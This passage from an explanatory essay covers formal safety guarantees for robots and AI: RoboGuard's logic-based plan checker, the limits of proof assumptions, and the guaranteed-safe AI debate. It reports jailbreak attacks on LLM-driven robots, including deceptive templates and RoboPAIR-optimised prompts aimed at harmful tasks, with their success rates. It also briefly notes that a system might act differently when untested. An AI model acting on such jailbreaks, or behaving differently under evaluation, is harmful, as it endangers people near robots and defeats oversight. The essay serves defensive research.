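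A fourth definition makes the robot responsible only for the area its sensors cover. It must be able to stop within that area, while others must avoid hitting it from behind. This is reasonable on a road with lanes, but less so on a ward, where a patient may not know which way the robot is facing.

### RoboGuard

A rule such as "do not harm anyone" has to be interpreted before it can be enforced, whereas braking distances can be calculated from equations. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that checks the plans of a robot whose planner is a language model. RoboGuard uses a language model to interpret the rules and logic to enforce them.

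The designer gives RoboGuard a few general rules and a list of the robot's possible actions. As the robot works, it builds a map of places, objects and people. A language model applies the rules to this map and writes the result in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must never happen or what must happen before something else. For example, it might turn "do not harm anyone" into "never go to region 4", because a person is standing there. The model does not receive the user's instructions, so a user cannot use them to make it drop a rule.

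An ordinary algorithm then translates the planner's proposal into the same language and checks it step by step against an automaton built from the formal rules. If the proposal complies, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that does comply. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan satisfies the formal rules whatever the planner proposed. The guarantee holds only if some plan can satisfy the rules, and none can if the language model wrote rules that contradict each other.

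They tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful task, such as blocking an emergency exit, knocking a shelf onto someone and finding the worst place to set off a bomb. They worded each task in ten ways and ran each wording in three simulated environments, for 210 trials per method of attack. The strongest attacks used RoboPAIR, the search program that Robey and colleagues had earlier used to attack other robots. The planner and RoboGuard both used GPT-4o.

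| How the attacker instructed the robot | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Prompts that RoboPAIR developed against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Prompts that RoboPAIR developed with full access to RoboGuard's workings | not applicable | 5.2% |

RoboGuard still allowed all the harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. Even if the trials were independent, 35 without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8 per cent, and the rate could be higher because the prompts were rewordings of the same seven tasks.

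The failures in simulation are consistent with the theorem, because the algorithm correctly enforced the formal rules it was given. The language model had written the wrong rules, for instance because it did not treat a hammer as a possible weapon. When the model had to write the rules without reasoning step by step, the share of unsafe plans in the office environments rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent.

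RoboGuard therefore has a proven part and a tested part, and the 5.2 per cent measures the tested part. The division is still useful because a designer can read the formal rules, and can improve the language model without repeating the proof.

### What every proof takes for granted

Proofs about robots start from assumptions that cannot be checked within the proof, beginning with the specification. The drawer rule requires a badge in the reader, so a robot that opens the drawer for a stolen badge complies with it. Pérez-Acle likewise notes that the forbidden operation in his theorems is a specified event, not a model of harm. Engineers can often repair a gap once someone notices it, for example by requiring a code as well as a badge, but no theorem establishes when they have found every gap.

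Sensors are another source of error. If a distance sensor is never wrong by more than five centimetres, the designer can add five centimetres to the braking condition, and the proof still holds. Mitsch and colleagues also prove versions of their results with bounded errors in position and speed. No such bound covers a glass door that the sensor misses altogether. RoboGuard has the same weakness because it can protect only people on the robot's map. In one trial, a robot was ordered to run into someone. RoboGuard allowed it to explore the building and wrote a rule against the collision only once the robot had found a person.

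The proof also depends on a model of the physical world, so the robot can crash even if every line of the proof is correct. Suppose a wet floor halves the robot's braking rate from 2 to 1 metres per second squared. The robot would now need 2.41 metres of clearance to accelerate safely, but its controller still requires only 1.31. If it accelerates at that distance, it will hit the wall at almost 1.5 metres per second.

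Mitsch and colleagues say that formal verification can show that a model contains no errors of the kind in question, but not that the model is realistic. They propose a monitor that checks the proof's assumptions against the robot's measurements as it drives. On the wet floor, such a monitor would detect that the robot was slowing down too little. It might detect this too late to keep the robot from hitting this wall, but in time to lower its speed before the next one.

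An inaccurate model can still support a valid guarantee if all its errors are on the side of caution. The proof for moving obstacles assumes that people can change direction instantly, which nobody can do, and this makes the guarantee stronger. But caution also limits what the robot can do. If the designer assumed that people might sprint at 10 metres per second, the robot would need almost 13 metres of free space before it could accelerate from 2 metres per second. Schneider describes the extreme case, a policy that enforces every safety rule by allowing no runs at all, so the system does nothing.

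The last assumption is that the machine matches the mathematics. The compiler, the processor and the proof checker must work correctly, and the wires from the gate to the lock must go where the diagram shows.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this method from braking distances to powerful AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describe a framework with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification in that model. The braking proof is a small example, with the equations of motion as its world model, a specification that forbids contact with the obstacle, and KeYmaera as its verifier.

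Supporters of the framework argue that tests can mislead, because a capable system might behave differently when it is not being tested, whereas a proof covers every situation in the model. The model may contain probabilities, and the result may be an upper limit on the probability of harm, so the framework does not require certainty about the world. Supporters also expect AI systems to write much of the models and proofs, while people and simple programs check the results. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme along these lines directed by Dalrymple.

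Critics doubt that anyone can supply the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs about the physical world hold at best for rough approximations of it. He also argued that the dangers people fear most, such as engineered diseases, involve biology and human behaviour too complicated to model. Nobody can write equations for what a population will do with a piece of information. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the world's present state that nobody could collect.

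The two sides disagree about how many important dangers engineers can model cautiously enough to be safe while still permitting useful work. Engineers can model a robot's stopping distance or the lock on a drawer this way, but at least for now they can't do the same for the rule "Never let a patient come to harm", because it would need a model of medicine and of what patients will do next.

Better AI systems would help more with producing proofs than with the other difficulties. AI systems already find and formalise proofs about small Turing machines, so better ones may well reduce the effort that Necula and Lee saw as the main obstacle. An AI system might also propose a world model, but a proof checker cannot establish that the model fits a hospital ward, so people would have to test it there.

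Work in 2026 reflects this division. In July, Ray classed many recent guardrails for AI agents as examples of the guaranteed-safe approach, including rule languages, program verifiers and logical checks on an agent's planned actions. Each has a fixed policy language and a checker, but Ray observes that the results reported for them are measured violation rates. Ray's own certificates either depend on the gate receiving correct answers to questions such as "does this message contain private data?" or limit an average error rate under statistical assumptions. Ray does not claim that they show an agent is safe in every sense people might care about.
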